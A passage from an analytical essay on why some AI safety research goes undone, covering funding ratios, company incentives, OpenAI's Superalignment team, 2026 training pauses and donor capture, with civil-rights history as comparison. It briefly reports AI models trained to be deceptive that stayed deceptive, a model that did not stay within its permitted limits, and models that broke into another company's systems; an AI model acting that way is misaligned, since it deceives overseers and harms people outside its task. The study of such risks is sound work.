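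Paper counts for present harms are less complete. The conference project has a category for ethics and fairness but reports yearly totals only for safety. Totals for ethics and fairness would also miss many papers, since many researchers in those areas publish elsewhere, such as at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Real-World Gaps* found that only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes risks from AI in use. This suggests that universities neglect those risks almost as much as companies do, but the figures cover only certain kinds of harm and certain institutions.

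### Choosing a denominator

A campaigner who wanted to show how neglected AI safety is could compare its philanthropic funding with big technology companies' capital spending. Philanthropists may give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion that year, or about $400 for every dollar of safety philanthropy.

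The comparison is misleading because capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment rather than research, and the companies will use much of this to serve customers. Building a data centre for email and advertising makes AI safety look more neglected, even though it adds no capabilities researchers. The $1.8 billion also leaves out the safety research that companies pay for themselves, although some of the chips in the $725 billion may run safety experiments. If the four companies cancelled half of their building plans, the ratio of safety funding to capital spending would double even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

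Comparing numbers of researchers seems better, but it would understate safety's share. The figure of 600 technical workers comes from a list of safety organisations, so it leaves out safety researchers in ordinary computer science departments, whom a count of all AI researchers would presumably include. Using that figure, safety's share would be 0.6% if the world had 100,000 AI researchers and 0.2% if it had 300,000.

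A fair ratio needs the same unit, years, institutions and inclusion rule for both kinds of research. The conference count comes closest, because safety papers and other papers went through the same review in the same year and the same model sorted them all.

| AI safety work | Compared with | Share | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1.8 billion of philanthropy expected in 2026 | About $725 billion of capital spending by four companies | 0.25% | Capital spending is not research |
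| About 56,000 articles, 2019–2024 (ETO) | About 2 million AI articles | 3% | Very broad definition, and old data |
| 585 conference papers, 2019–2024 (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | 31,566 accepted papers | 1.9% | Old data |
| 999 conference papers, 2026 (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | 11,979 accepted papers | 8.3% | Leaves out reports and blog posts |

The last figure is more than thirty times the first. Readers will probably assume that almost nobody works on safety if they hear that it gets a quarter of one per cent, but they may wonder why people still call it neglected if they hear that it accounts for one in twelve papers at the main conferences.

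A fair spending ratio would be what a company spends on safety research, including staff and computing, divided by what it spends on all AI research.

### What counts as AI safety

The wide definition in *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, would change which research counts as AI safety. They think that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that these researchers in practice treat the field as being about catastrophe. For example, one influential paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined its subject as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". With that emphasis, work on bias, privacy or misinformation looks marginal.

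Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this matters in practice because the boundaries of a field affect who reads whose work, who gets grants and which experts politicians listen to. If everyone who works to reduce harm from AI belonged to one field, people could judge each project by how much harm it was likely to prevent. The definition would still mostly exclude, for example, work on whether a company has any right to the power that AI gives it, because that question is about legitimacy rather than harm.

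This is a reasonable argument about how researchers should organise themselves, but a merged total could hide gaps in research on present harms too. The total would put "AI safety" funding at over $1 billion a year, even if none of that money went to research on whether hiring software discriminates against disabled people.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) look for a way for the two camps to work together without merging. They describe four ways the camps deal with their differences: confronting each other, ignoring each other, coexisting separately, and working on problems that both care about. They favour the last. Their map of the research covers 3,550 papers, but they curated the set themselves, so its size doesn't show how big either field is.

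ETO's definition, set out in *How we define AI safety*, falls somewhere between the narrow and the wide one. It covers research that aims to make deployed AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects, including studies of biased systems and work on alignment. It excludes studies of how AI might destabilise governments, most policy research, and most studies of the conditions of people who label training data. The resulting total is too broad for anyone interested in loss of control, and it leaves out research on some of the labour abuses that critics of present-day AI complain about most.

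Even a count that defines safety narrowly can hide topics with few papers. Nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count are about interpretability or alignment training. Only nine are about control, and five are about "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. But these topics are not necessarily short of support. Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on control, may get more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, so control research could be growing quickly in reports and blog posts while remaining almost absent from the conferences.

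### Why the field is the size it is

These figures don't show whether the interests of agenda-setters keep either field small, which would have to be true for it to be undone science. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety give a more ordinary explanation, which is a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main thing limiting its work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can find and assess projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, which gives its writer good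 reason to make the shortage sound severe, but the rapid rise in grants makes the claim fairly credible.

If this is right, much of what still holds safety research back is a shortage of grantmakers and researchers, which doesn't obviously benefit anyone. The British programme gives some reason for doubt, since it rejected more than nine in ten applicants. But it invited only 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded most of those, so many of the others may have had weak or irrelevant ideas. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Some research that people want to do will therefore go unfunded because of a funder's priorities, however much total funding grows.

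The growth since 2023 makes it hard to argue that anyone is holding back AI safety research as a whole. It is more plausible that particular topics are missing, such as those whose results could force a company to delay a product. Totals can't show whether this is true, since a company could publish hundreds of papers on interpretability and still avoid a study that might embarrass it. Totals also don't explain why research on present harms receives less money. The reason could be donors' preferences, the lower cost of the research, or the difficulty of getting data from companies.

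## Why AI companies leave some safety research undone

AI companies help set the agenda for safety research because they control much of the money, equipment, data and jobs it needs. Their interests could therefore explain why some of that research stays undone.

### Who pays and who benefits

A company that investigates the dangers of its own systems pays for the researchers and computing power, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a study costs $20 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. If the company would have borne only 1% of that harm, in lawsuits and lost customers, the study saves it $10 million. The company therefore loses $10 million on research whose benefit to society is fifty times its cost. The think tank IFP makes a similar argument about misuse in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of research proposals. It says that AI companies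 have some reason to stop people misusing their models, but that in the worst case the public could stand to lose far more than the companies would.

Competition can lead an AI company to neglect even research on extinction risks, although its owners would die with everyone else. Caution protects them only if it makes the catastrophe less likely. If one company stops for six months to study a dangerous tendency and a rival releases a similar system in the meantime, the danger arrives anyway and the careful company loses customers. In the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků and colleagues argue that this kind of race favours speed over safety. They expect that industry won't prioritise safety science on its own, and they want governments to fund it.

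Outsiders could do the research that companies leave undone if they had the means. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that private laboratories have better access than universities to data, computing power and engineers. Academics now struggle to examine the most advanced models or reproduce results that depend on them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists some of the information that only the companies can see, including records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Academics who work with a company to get access typically need its approval to publish.

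Companies withhold records that would let a researcher measure harm partly because the same records could help someone sue the company or help its competitors.

Outsiders struggle to check even the safety work that companies do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work, so either result can mislead on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' written safety policies and found that only OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, described any outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and neither required it.

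### What companies publish

If companies choose research that suits them, their publications should show it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant titles and a first author at one of the companies. They sorted the 80 papers they found into eleven topics drawn from earlier research agendas and discussions with experts.

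For each topic, they also asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Topic | Papers | What a company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 | Better understanding of its models, but perhaps more regulation |
| Robustness (coping with unusual inputs) | 10 | Products that customers can use where mistakes are costly |
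| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators, but bad publicity if a model fails |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Less useful AI agents |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Little for many years |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Fewer embarrassing leaks and easier compliance with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Public alarm, regulation and legal liability |
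| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | AI agents that cooperate better, but little blame if they fail |
| Control | 0 | Little, but no obvious harm |

The largest topic also has the clearest commercial use. It includes training on human ratings, which researchers first developed for safety but also makes a chatbot much better at doing what users ask. Even within this topic, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that already worked over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge.

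Companies' incentives to do control research are closer to neutral. The research brings a company little publicity and doesn't make a model more capable, although it might let the company use a model it doesn't fully trust. The subject was also very new, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere explicitly presented as control research. They expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed that it worked.

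Model organisms are a harder case, because a successful experiment can hurt the company that pays for it. In one experiment, researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Such a result could worry customers and give legislators a reason to act. After an accident, a court could also be more likely to find the company negligent than if it had never done the experiment, because the company would have known about the danger.

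Research on power-seeking could also hurt a company's business. An AI agent that manages a supply chain has to make long-term plans and keep pursuing its goals, and the same tendencies could lead it to acquire too much power. Research that weakened them might make the agent safer but less valuable.

Companies have reason to develop safety evaluations, because regulators increasingly ask for them and good results reassure customers, but they also have reason to make the tests easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, since a company can choose one whose tests are easier. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists might usefully fund evaluations, no matter how much of this work companies did themselves.

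*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identifies model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as topics that companies had little incentive to study and that might progress slowly without outside funding. Model organisms fit the theory of undone science best, since a company may benefit from not knowing the results. Safety by design looks more like ordinary research that takes too long to produce a return, and many funders with no product to protect would also hesitate to support it.

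The match between companies' incentives and the papers they publish is far from perfect. Honest AI would be very useful to companies, but the search found only three company papers on it, perhaps because the methods were immature or the companies kept their results private. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms even though the company had reasons to avoid it. The search also missed published DeepMind research on how AI systems cooperate.

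Adding or removing three papers would change the findings for most of the smaller topics. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the counts may have influenced their judgement. They left out the values of staff and leaders, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

### Would universities choose differently?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a newer count, compares companies with universities, which Delaney and colleagues did not do. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. These made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The definition is broad and includes work on making products reliable, but the companies don't look less interested in safety than the universities.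 The count's eight categories are too broad to show whether research on model organisms or control has grown.

Published papers may also reflect companies' work less accurately than they used to. In the same count, published AI research declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons.

The wider academic literature also concentrates on a few topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and 72% of them are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Much of this literature comes from universities, which don't sell chatbots.

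One explanation is that researchers everywhere choose problems they can make quick progress on. Almost 94% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* relied on automated metrics, which let a researcher test an idea without studying people or waiting for an accident. A kind of AI that doesn't exist yet is much harder to score.

Another possible explanation is that universities follow the companies. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) lists several reasons why AI researchers pay more attention to some harms than others. Some harms are easier to detect, and research on them brings quicker results, but the paper also cites companies' concern with profits and regulation, and industry's position as the leader of the field and the employer of its best people. For example, companies have no apparent financial reason to build assistants that encourage people to use them less. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge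 that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

Counting papers can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would lead universities and companies to publish on the same topics. Better evidence would be decisions inside a company where managers had to choose between giving resources to safety researchers and giving them to others.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, for example, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company admitted that it had no solution yet and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked there for years.

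OpenAI's promise of 20% covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its total had later grown fivefold, the promised amount would have been 4% of the new total. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never explained how to spread the amount over the four years. The promise could have meant 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

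About six people who knew the team's work spoke to Kahn anonymously. They agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. Its share of the company's quarterly computing budget was much smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

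Office politics seem to have made the team's shortages worse. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages grew worse after this. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source put less weight on the boardroom fight, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start.

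Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing the project, and gave them other jobs in the company. Several soon left. Fortune (2024) lists Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the December experiments, among the safety researchers who had left by August.

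There is a reasonable case for moving safety researchers closer to the rest of a company's work, where they may have more influence on its models. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described its reorganisation as folding the safety team into its wider research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by promising to keep improving their safety work. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about controlling future ones. This may be better science, but it also favours research that helps OpenAI release its next product over research on problems that customers don't have yet.

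Kahn's account relies on anonymous sources, some of whom may have resented OpenAI's treatment of the team, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But the sources also had reason to keep quiet, because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

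Even if the account is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders feared what the team might discover. Chips were scarce, and the leaders apparently preferred to use them for other things. That kind of neglect is milder than suppression, but it fits the theory of undone science, which doesn't require anyone to forbid the research. The residents of Norco couldn't afford the state's monitoring equipment, and Superalignment similarly depended on other people for chips, even though it had a co-founder in charge and a public promise of resources.

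### Pauses and a weaker pledge

Companies do sometimes put safety ahead of products, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

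OpenAI also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits on what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the strongest evidence against a cynical view of company research, because OpenAI ran tests that could delay a product and then delayed it when the results were bad.

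The evidence is somewhat weaker because OpenAI acted after its models had attacked another company, when another accident could have brought lawsuits and new laws. It is easier for a company to act on a bad test result when ignoring it is so risky. Earlier research, when a danger is still theoretical and no one outside is watching, is a harder test of a company's priorities.

A pause in training can still change those priorities. If a company cannot resume training without better safeguards, research on safeguards is the fastest way to restart, so managers have a strong reason to give it chips and staff. A pledge to pause before any accident happens creates the same incentive earlier.

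Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

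One sincere argument for the change is that the world might be more dangerous if Anthropic stopped alone and a less careful company took its place. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close gives little protection when a company is most tempted to neglect safety research. The change also removes some of the pressure to finish that research in time. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as its later pauses show, though those covered only particular tests and kinds of training.

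### What staff can change

People who care about safety have influenced what AI companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* attributes the companies' focus partly to profit and partly to a belief in catastrophic risks that early safety researchers brought with them. Strauss and colleagues, who wrote the paper, regret this influence because they think it draws attention away from harm to today's users. Their complaint assumes that safety-minded employees have some say in the research.

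Employees can also leave. Delaney and colleagues expected a good reputation for safety to help companies recruit, and Leike announced after resigning from OpenAI that he would continue his safety research at Anthropic. A company that neglects its safety researchers may lose them to a competitor, so it has some reason to give them interesting work. The same work would be harder to do outside the industry, where they might not have access to unreleased models.

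Their influence has limits, however. According to Goldman (2024), Leike told OpenAI's remaining staff when he left that he was counting on them to change the company's culture. They could argue for safety research but couldn't allocate chips to it. Altman was among those who could, and he had publicly supported the work, but his company still refused the team's requests.

Support from staff therefore shows mainly that AI companies employ people who want safety research. It is better evidence of the companies' own priorities when the supporters control budgets and use that control at some cost to the business. Amodei and Pachocki have much more control over budgets than most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies' leaders appear to back research that improves their products or helps them recover from an accident. They have given much less reason to believe they will fund research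 whose main result might be a long delay.

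## How wealthy funders shape what gets studied

Most philanthropists have no AI product to sell, so they could pay for research that AI companies avoid. But donors have their own priorities, and they can fund one neglected topic while leaving another unfunded.

### A breast cancer charity

This can happen even without a rich donor, as one of the case studies collected by Frickel and colleagues shows. Sahra Gibbon studied a leading British breast cancer research charity between 1999 and 2001 and again in 2005 and 2006. She attended its events, read its publicity, ran five focus groups and held more than 45 interviews with fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff.

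Breast cancer already had a large and successful movement, but most of the women Gibbon met raised money rather than arguing about which research to fund. One was having chemotherapy when she read in a magazine about the charity's £1,000 fundraising challenge. She wanted to "put something back" and later helped with tasks such as proofreading.

The fundraising supported basic research in genetics. The women felt strongly that it would be wrong to interfere in the scientists' work, and very few saw their involvement as a way to influence the charity's research priorities. Many thought that training more patients to have a say in research might lower its quality, but a few wanted such training so that people would take them more seriously.

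Research into environmental causes of breast cancer remained marginal, as did the campaigners who wanted it. Frickel and colleagues describe parts of such movements as "captured by mainstream research", meaning that some advocates end up supporting the priorities experts have already chosen.

The women agreed without being paid to, and Gibbon connects their deference to a long British tradition in which the public gives to cancer charities and scientists look for a cure. But her interviews can't show how much that deference mattered. Women who cared most about environmental causes of cancer may never have joined this charity, and its scientists might have preferred genetics whatever their supporters said. Gibbon also thought scientists might eventually fill the gap themselves, since some had begun to study how genes and the environment interact.

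### Money after protest

A rich patron can have more influence than thousands of small donors, because a group that loses that patron may lose most of its income. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined newspaper data on protests with data on funding to examine whether money from outside patrons had helped to start the American civil rights movement, and whether it later co-opted or channelled the movement. Channelling means steering a movement towards professional organisations and away from mass protest, which a patron can do without asking anyone to give up their goals.

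*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides that summarises the study, reports that people mobilised before the outside money arrived, so patrons probably did not create the movement. The timing is consistent with channelling, in which patrons responded to the protests by funding the groups that alarmed them least, but it is also consistent with patrons simply noticing the problem late.

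The lecturer also charts the income of seven civil rights organisations and concludes that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates. Moderate groups could gain without changing their views, because donors only had to choose between existing groups.

AI safety had advocates before it had rich donors, and it now has far more professional researchers than marchers. Donors may have contributed to this imbalance, but research also needs trained full-time staff more than marches do.

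### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) calls it "movement capture" when private funders use their money to influence a civil rights organisation's agenda, and she thinks the idea could apply to other groups too. She expects it to happen most when an organisation is young and has few possible funders, or when its finances are unstable.

Her example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose biggest funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about a million dollars until Roger Baldwin, founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away through a board of left-wing activists. Garland told the board not to use the money to control the policy of any group it supported.

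At the time, the NAACP's priority was fighting racial violence, because it believed Black Americans needed protection from mobs before they could enjoy other rights. In 1922 the Fund gave it $2,500 to publicise a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate.

In May 1929 the Fund's board stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the board, had advised it in 1924 to put the campaign against lynching first. Fairer funding for Black schools was the last of his five proposals. But a board committee's 1929 plan set aside only $10,000 for the campaign against lynching, the smallest item in a budget of about $300,000. In 1930 the board approved a smaller plan by six votes to five. It offered $100,000 for lawsuits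 over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, and left out the campaign against lynching.

Francis found letters that show how the NAACP's staff felt about this. Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the Fund's board, complained in March 1930 that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long to draft the plan. White replied that if Ernst told him exactly what he wanted, "I will give you what you want". When White sent the draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship".

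She also sorted the topics in the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence got more attention than labour, education or voting every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. The minutes alone would be weak evidence, since any board will discuss work it has just been funded to do. The letters are stronger because they show a grantee writing a plan to suit a funder.

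The NAACP was in no position to refuse the Garland Fund. No foundation had supported it before, no individual had given it $1,000 or more, and its legal defence fund had reached only $1,068 in 1924.

### Who captured whom?

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, disputed this account in a published exchange with Francis. According to Dan Ernst's summary, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt argues that the NAACP's leaders also quietly turned the Fund's money towards an agenda they already had. This is plausible because Johnson belonged to both organisations and sat on the committee that drew up the plan. In June 1930 he drafted a programme that began with the unequal division of public school money, though the Fund had dropped lynching as an issue by then.

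The Great Depression also narrowed the campaign. According to Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, it reduced the Fund's assets so much that the grant came to barely $30,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, focused on schools because the $10,000 he then had would not cover a national campaign on transport as well. A lack of money explains part of the shift to education, but not the earlier decision to leave out lynching.

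Witt calculates that the lawsuits took only 3% of the money the Fund used in its twenty years. This is good evidence that the Fund did not care mainly about lawsuits, but weak evidence about its influence on the NAACP, because a grant that is small for the donor can still be the largest the recipient has ever had. Witt also finds that NAACP leaders believed newspaper advertisements paid for by the Fund had sharply reduced lynchings in the mid-1920s, which may matter more. If they were right, their priorities may have changed partly because lynchings had declined.

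Francis accepts that the NAACP needed the money to survive and acted with that in mind. She thinks this explanation is incomplete because it ignores race. In her account, white board members controlled the money, and Black leaders could resist them only discreetly. Her evidence of pressure is strong, although it can't show how much the NAACP would have achieved against lynching without the grant. She also says *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools, would never have happened without the Fund.

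### Few donors with many ties

AI safety meets some of the conditions in which Francis expects capture. Based on the totals above, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three-fifths of the field's philanthropic money in 2025, and it may supply a little over half in 2026. Researchers whose work it doesn't want to fund can still apply elsewhere, but most of the money is not available to them.

The main donors also help decide who enters the field. Transformer reports that a "tight circle" of donors with ties to effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS. It also describes close personal connections. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and is married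 to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

These connections don't make a grant improper, and people generally seem to handle them in good faith, according to Transformer's sources. But a researcher may still hesitate to publish something that would embarrass a friend, a funder or a likely future employer, particularly when all three know each other.

Relying on a few donors is also risky because one of them may run out of money. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Many of the fund's grants went to organisations, researchers and media projects that spread concern about AI. FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved less than a year after its money had begun to transform the field.

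AI safety kept growing after FTX collapsed, so it clearly didn't depend on FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. But a bankruptcy like this makes capture more likely, because groups that have lost a funder must quickly please another. The collapse alone doesn't tell us whether groups changed their research plans to please new funders, which would be capture, or only dismissed some staff, which would not.

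Some donors also have money in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, so it would lose money if research it funded led to a long halt in AI development that lowered the company's value. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who plan to give away their wealth have the same conflict until they sell their shares. Musk is in a similar position, and OpenAI helps fund the British government's alignment grants. These ties give donors a motive to avoid some questions, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

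### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Donors can influence a field without attaching conditions to grants. Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They identified four channels through which it develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagined a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading papers on how to make them safer. Donors may have paid for several of these influences, though none told her what to study.

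Prizes probably give a donor the most direct control, because the donor can choose the question before anyone starts work. Forecasts also affect what gets studied, though less obviously, because a five-year study looks pointless if powerful AI is two years away. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AI to take off that soon may feel they have no time to stand around writing.

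Forums can also keep people out. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, applicants must first win "significant trust" from its members, typically by posting good work on LessWrong. Having a job in alignment isn't enough. A newcomer who has to impress existing members has good reason to work on problems those members already find interesting.

Like the supporters of the breast cancer charity, newcomers to AI safety learn their priorities from experts they admire. But the charity's supporters mostly raised money, whereas many newcomers to AI safety become researchers and can later change what the field studies.

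Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other AI research communities in any depth, so they can't show that AI safety is unusual. Most sciences have mentors, prizes and gatekeepers. Researchers may also have agreed with their donors before receiving any money. A donor can narrow a field by funding people who already share his views, but he hasn't captured them in the way Francis describes, because they would have wanted to do the same research anyway.

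### Questions that patrons might avoid

The clearest evidence that patrons discourage awkward research comes from a company, OpenAI. A former employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work. He said this affected which projects people took on, because they didn't want to put time into work they might not be allowed to publish. A former researcher, possibly the same person, said the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

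This evidence is thin, but it describes the same kind of private decision that Kempner heard about from scientists who avoided controversial subjects. It also shows why a list of rejected papers would understate the problem, since researchers who expect rejection may never begin the study.

The evidence about philanthropists is weaker and is mostly opinion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". He blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the subject's appeal in a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

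If Hendrycks is right, donors have helped crowd people into one topic, leaving fewer for others. But the conference count described earlier linked only a minority of safety papers to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders. Even if it missed many links, a lot of researchers seem to have chosen similar topics without these donors' help. Companies can also lose interest in a topic. Google DeepMind, for example, has cut back some of its own work on mechanistic interpretability.

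Other suspicions about philanthropists are inferred from their interests or beliefs. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer not to find out whether safety requires a ten-year halt. A donor who has given hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent an AI takeover might be slow to fund a study that could show that a takeover is very unlikely.

Beliefs can distort research even when nobody has money at stake. A paper cited by Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, to studies of ape language fifty years ago. Those researchers were so eager to see apes talk that they read too much into the animals' behavior. The paper takes the risk of rogue AI seriously but warns that a tight-knit group of researchers who already fear it may make the same mistake. Donors who share the group's fears are unlikely to notice the mistake.

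Donors don't always avoid funding criticism of themselves. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published this account of the field's personal ties and groupthink. The same article accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", or using warnings about AI to present themselves as the responsible people to build it.

A case like the NAACP's would be hard to document in AI safety today, even if one existed. Archives had kept both sides' letters, so Francis could read them. Grantmakers rarely publish the proposals they reject, and researchers who hope for another grant have good reason not to complain.

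### The case for donors

Donors can reply that without them there would have been much less AI safety research to influence. They paid for it when most academics dismissed the subject and American federal agencies showed little interest. The Garland Fund's directors could have made a similar argument, since other wealthy donors had thought the NAACP too radical. In his later book about the Fund, quoted in ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund*, Witt writes that its resources "allowed its directors to put issues on the political agenda". This is a fair defence of the Fund, but it also describes what worries Francis, because the directors chose the issues.

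In *What Money Can Do*, Dudziak (2025) hopes that today's rich will not use the Fund as a template. She prefers the example of Charles Feeney, who gave away his fortune "without a master plan". In the 1910s, W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, similarly distrusted grants that required Black organisations to cooperate with a white board, and preferred money they could use independently. An AI safety group with such a grant could study a question its donor disliked, although the donor could still refuse to renew the grant.

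Having several funders also helps, provided they make up their own minds. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of rejection at each of five funders. The chance that all five say no is about 33% if they decide independently, but stays at 80% if they all share the same objection.

AI safety's funders fall between these extremes. Many share ties to effective altruism, but the British government has different reasons for funding research and has to answer to voters. Many staff at AI companies may soon become donors, which would make it easier to find money for most unpopular ideas. But donors who still hold shares in those companies might not fund research on whether the companies should stop developing AI.

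## The case that research on present harms is the undone science

Some critics of the AI industry think donors and companies have funded the wrong research. In their view, the people who most need research are those AI systems already harm.

The best known of these critics is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She has written with the philosopher Émile Torres and with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The AI Now Institute makes related arguments about the power of technology companies.

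### What the critics argue

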